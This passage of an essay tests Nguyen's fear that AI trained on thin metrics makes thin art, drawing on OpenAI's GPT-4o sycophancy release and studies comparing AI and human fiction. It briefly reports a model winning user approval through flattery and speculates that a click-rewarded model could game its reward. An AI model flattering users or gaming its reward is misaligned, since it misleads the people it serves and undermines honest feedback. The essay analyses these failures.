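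OpenAI's account of its testing is more damaging. Before the release, it ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results with the old model's. These users seemed to like the update, and the automated tests also looked good, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

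This is very close to Nguyen's account of what institutions can see. People with good judgment at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong, but their unease was hard to weigh against favorable figures. The company had this subtler evidence and discounted it, whereas Nguyen's borrowed metaphor would suggest that it was blind to the evidence.

OpenAI then promised to change. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it committed to blocking a release over concerns it can't perfectly quantify, even when an A/B test looks good. These promises are weaker evidence than OpenAI's description of what it had already done, since long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click. The fuller account also lists "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI compares in its A/B tests, without specifying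 which patterns. This is the closest the account comes to Nguyen's engagement hours, and it is a check on a finished model, not a reward during training.

### Where the target proved thin

Nguyen's forecast has held up best for how developers choose training data. OpenAI and LAION both had far more material than people could judge, so both sorted it with a simple program that had learned from votes, ratings or resemblance to approved texts. The smaller fine-tuning sets are an exception, because people can write the examples themselves, as they do for some of OpenAI's sets.

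OpenAI also relied on a simple measure when it judged the finished GPT-4o release, giving users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. One release is not enough to show that this is usual.

The rewards have not been thin in general, although Porter's argument suggested they would be. A score can draw on a written standard or a test of correctness as well as on clicks. OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained the flattery until the update weakened that signal. LitBench shows how thin a reward for fiction can be when it is based only on votes. None of these developers reports rewarding a model for the hours people spend with it, the measure that worried Nguyen most.

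## Has AI-made art turned out as thin as he feared?

Nguyen's second claim is that machines trained on thin measures will make thin art. To see what this would mean, suppose a company has a large collection of stories that vary in artistic worth and in how many clicks they attract. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.3, so better stories tend to attract slightly more clicks. The company keeps only the top 1 percent by clicks.

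The kept stories average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in clicks. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one of the mean.) Their average worth rises by only 0.3 times as much, or about 0.8 standard deviations, and a story at that level is better than 79 percent of the pile. Only about one in 18 of them would be among the best 1 percent by worth. If the company could measure worth itself, average worth would rise by the full 2.7 standard deviations, and a story at that level is better than 99.6 percent of the pile.

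Selecting by a thin measure can therefore improve art and still miss most of the possible improvement. It lowers average worth only if the more popular stories tend to be worse. The example treats worth as a single number, which Nussbaum would reject, but someone who believes in several kinds of worth can repeat the calculation for each.

Nguyen feared that companies would miss most of art's value. He didn't say that their machines would write worse than people do, so it isn't enough to ask whether readers like AI-made art, or even prefer it to human work. A better test would compare AI-made art with what the same machine could make if someone gave it a richer target.

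The calculation may also overstate how well clicks select for worth, because in it the company only chooses among stories that already exist. A model rewarded for clicks writes new ones, and it may find ways to attract clicks that have nothing to do with worth, much as a chatbot can win a thumbs-up through flattery. A positive correlation between clicks and worth could then shrink or even turn negative.

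### What general readers preferred

The best-known early result comes from Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. They had 696 people rate a sample of ten poems, half by the real poets, on 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher on average, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem. Few participants knew much about poetry. In a companion experiment, 90 percent said they read it a few times a year or less.

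In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) examined all 50 AI poems. He set aside one that merely quoted Chaucer, and found that 42 of the other 49 used four-line stanzas and all but two used the same kind of alternating meter. He saw hardly any original thoughts or phrases in the collection. But he agreed with Porter and Machery that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and he thought that preference "may be perfectly reasonable". Most of the human poets in the study were difficult and had not been writing for a mass audience. Davis suspected that Kipling or Dorothy Parker would have done better.

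In another early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. A separate group of 600 people then judged the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and readers also found them better written and more enjoyable. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories from both assisted groups were more like one another, a drawback that readers of a single story can't see. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range in similarity among the unassisted stories.

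People wrote these stories and the machine supplied only ideas, so the experiment doesn't directly test machine art. But it shows that each work in a collection can score higher while the collection becomes less varied. The calculation above misses this loss because it measures only the average.

In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by people, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. The quiz is weak evidence about art. The blogger mleddy (2026) pointed out in *AI or Humans?* that the AI model Claude had chosen the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and charts, noted that the passages were short and isolated, so the quiz didn't test whether a longer work would stay coherent.

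### Training on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came closer to the comparison needed to test Nguyen's claim. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to imitate these authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers had 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

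The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the results blind, with no writer judging their own work. The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with a smaller group of lay judges, reports that they did so in 82.7 percent of cases. The general readers leaned toward the AI excerpts on writing quality, choosing them 50 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model.

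For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to produce each passage from its description, leaving out the passages used as the basis for the test. After this training, the experts tended to favor the AI excerpts. The estimated chance that a trained writer would pick the AI excerpt as better written rose to 58 percent, and for general readers it was 70 percent. On faithfulness to the author's style, the figures were 74 and 80 percent.

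In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Nguyen wrote that vast data sets cannot be "hand-picked for some sensitive, subtle value". That is still true of pretraining, but this experiment suggests that a trainer may not need to hand-pick so much. Pretraining supplies grammar, general knowledge and a wide range of styles, and a small chosen set can then steer the model. The median cost per author was $81 for training and 100,000 words of raw output. At the prices the researchers give, training used roughly 1 to 11 million tokens per author, a tiny fraction of the number used to pretrain GPT-3. Within that range, models trained on more text did not produce better results.

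The method also doesn't require turning literary judgment into a score. During fine-tuning the model still learns to predict the next word, as it did in pretraining, but now in books that somebody admired enough to choose. A single editor could supply the judgment by choosing the books, without having to explain what makes Han Kang good.

This evidence has limits. The excerpts were short, and because each was based on a real passage, the original author had already decided what would happen in it. The judgment of quality was also second-hand, since critics and prize committees had recognized these writers long before. A model trained this way can write more like an admired novelist, but that is well short of producing new work that earns similar admiration in its own right. Still, the same underlying model went from losing to winning among expert readers when its makers gave it a better-chosen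 target. This supports Nguyen's view that targets matter but counts against his view that rich ones are out of reach.

### Fiction from newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool, notes that models' apparent skill at creative writing has improved with new releases. The largest recent comparison is by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 short stories from published books, inferred a writing prompt from each, and had five models write their own versions, which brought the total to more than 61,000 stories of about 5,000 words on average. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each story's plot, characters, style and structure. These are some of the differences:

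| Feature of the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

The first row is the most relevant to Nguyen because he draws on Nussbaum, who values fiction for the work readers do in judging what matters. An AI story about a grieving character typically ends with the narrator explaining what the character has learned from grief, which leaves readers less of that work to do.

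AI stories were also more alike. Russell and colleagues measured how far each story's features were from those of its nearest neighbors. Of the six stories written to each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. An unusual story can be a bad one, and the comparison somewhat favors the human stories, because editors had selected them for publication, while the AI stories were unrevised answers to a prompt. Even so, the result fits earlier research, which *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) sums up as finding AI literature "both shallow and narrow".

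It is less clear that thin measures of popularity are to blame. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares a model built for fiction with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and suggests instead that general assistants learn to answer questions, resolve uncertainty and give information directly, which is more useful in a reply about taxes than in a ghost story. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain the narrators who state the theme.

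*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offers some support for Nguyen's fear. It examines 1,389 very short stories by models at different stages of training, and finds that the training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable. If training for helpfulness is the cause, Nguyen was right to expect a mismatch between the target and the value of art, but he had the wrong target in mind. Training a model to be a good assistant may make its fiction dull, even if the company never measures clicks.

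### The untested case of games

Nguyen worried most about games, which none of these experiments tested. The closest evidence is in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), a study of more than 500,000 English-language conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. Over a third involved making fiction, including role-play, and a small number of heavy users accounted for much of it. Some of these users, whom the researchers call "infinite story demanders", repeatedly asked for variations on nearly the same story, sometimes for months.

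Gupta and colleagues think many of these users simply enjoy seeing the same story turn out differently each time, though their behavior may look like the compulsion Nguyen feared. A log of conversations can't show which explanation is right. To test this properly, researchers would have one system design some games to increase playing time and others to win the approval of experienced designers, then ask players some weeks later whether they were glad to have played.

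### Objections to the essay

Nguyen's argument can sound like snobbery about popular taste. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) give this objection some support, even though they call AI art kitsch, meaning work made for mass appeal with little artistic purpose. They cite psychological research suggesting that people have good reasons to like familiar, easily understood things, and that the taste for kitsch grows when people feel vulnerable. In their experiment, readers compared winning stories from a flash fiction contest with GPT-4o stories on the same premises, and generally enjoyed GPT-4o's more. Readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing picked the AI story as kitschier in 85 percent of judgments, compared with only 32 percent among those who took it to mean bad art.

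But Nguyen can accept that popular taste is often sound and still object to how companies measure it, since a vote leaves out the reader's reasons. Popular taste also varies. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.08 for the prompted excerpts, while the trained writers scored 0.41. A model trained on the average of such votes may suit few of those readers.

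A second difficulty is that people who make art for a living already aim for the same metrics, which suggests that AI changes very little. Nguyen's own example, *House of Cards*, is a human-made series. Gupta and colleagues describe self-publishing platforms that sometimes pay writers by the number of pages people read, and link such incentives to the generic forms and repetition in much of that market.

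The objection is right that the fault lies with institutions more than machines, and Nguyen would presumably agree. But AI lowers the cost of producing text. The writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, while a fine-tuned model produced that much raw text for between $25 and $276, though it would still need a good deal of editing. A human novelist who is paid by the page can also follow her own standard and write a strange chapter, even if she loses by it, whereas a model has no such standard unless its training has given it one.

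But users can ask for something other than the default. Those in the study by Gupta and colleagues often wanted very particular combinations of characters and genres. One user took a story that no studio would have commissioned, a time-travel romance about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, and revised it in more than 30 conversations.

How far such steering goes seems to depend on how much the user contributes. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a program that estimates whether a document's ideas came from a person or from AI, regardless of who wrote the sentences. They gave GPT-5.6 models prompts based on human documents, ranging from a bare topic to a full outline. The program attributed the ideas to AI in 95 percent of the documents generated from bare topics and 7 percent of those generated from full outlines. The largest drop came when the prompts began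 to include content as well as structure. The program doesn't assess how good the ideas are, but the result suggests that a user who wants an odd story has to supply many of the odd ideas.

Skilled prompting may not be enough to make AI fiction more varied. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports a study in which expert prompts changed the conventions a model followed but did not reliably make its plots seem more diverse. It also describes early findings that the same model writes very different fiction under different prompts and ways of working. Steering can therefore help people who put in the effort, but others will get stories that fit the company's training target.

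In *Games & Metrics*, an interview with Nguyen about his book *The Score*, the podcaster Michael Garfield suggests that we may be "no longer bound to one canonical version of anything", because language models can translate between perspectives and fit an explanation to one person. He asks whether AI is the final triumph of institutional metrics or a way to loosen their hold. If each reader had a model that learned her tastes, no institution would need a single standard for everyone.

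This would solve the problem of uniformity, but not necessarily the problem of thinness. A model still needs some signal to learn a person's tastes from, and if that signal is how long she keeps reading, the measure is still thin, even if it is specific to her. Netflix could offer every customer a different series and still judge each one by hours watched. Such a model might also give her only what she already wants. Gupta and colleagues worry about a "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs and reads stories without meeting another human mind, whereas Nguyen valued narratives partly because they acquaint us with perspectives other than our own.

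Garfield's hope is more plausible if the model learns from what a reader tells it in words. A reader could say that she wants books that unsettle her and explain why the last one failed, and a language model could use that detail. The result would again depend on the training target, because a company might not train its model to act on her explanation if that led her to read less.

### Ted Chiang's objection

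The science fiction writer Ted Chiang is more pessimistic about AI art than Nguyen, and for a different reason. According to the summary of his 2024 *New Yorker* essay, an artist "makes choices that are fundamentally alien to artificial intelligence". In an interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said he could hardly imagine AI helping writers do good work. He said a writer's medium is sentences, and he didn't know what a technology that gave more control over them would look like. He compared AI's potential in creative writing to that of scanography, a small genre of visual art made with digital scanners.

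Chiang and Nguyen are both suspicious of what companies want from the technology, but a better training target would resolve only Nguyen's worry. He had no objection in principle to a machine making art, so a model trained on well-chosen novels would succeed by his standard if it moved its readers and showed them unfamiliar ways of feeling. Chiang would still object that the work lacked an artist's choices.

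Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in the fine-tuning experiment after revealing which excerpts were AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. Learning what they had preferred also moved some of them toward Chiang's position, and they began to see the purpose of writing more in the process and the intention behind it than in the quality of the finished text.
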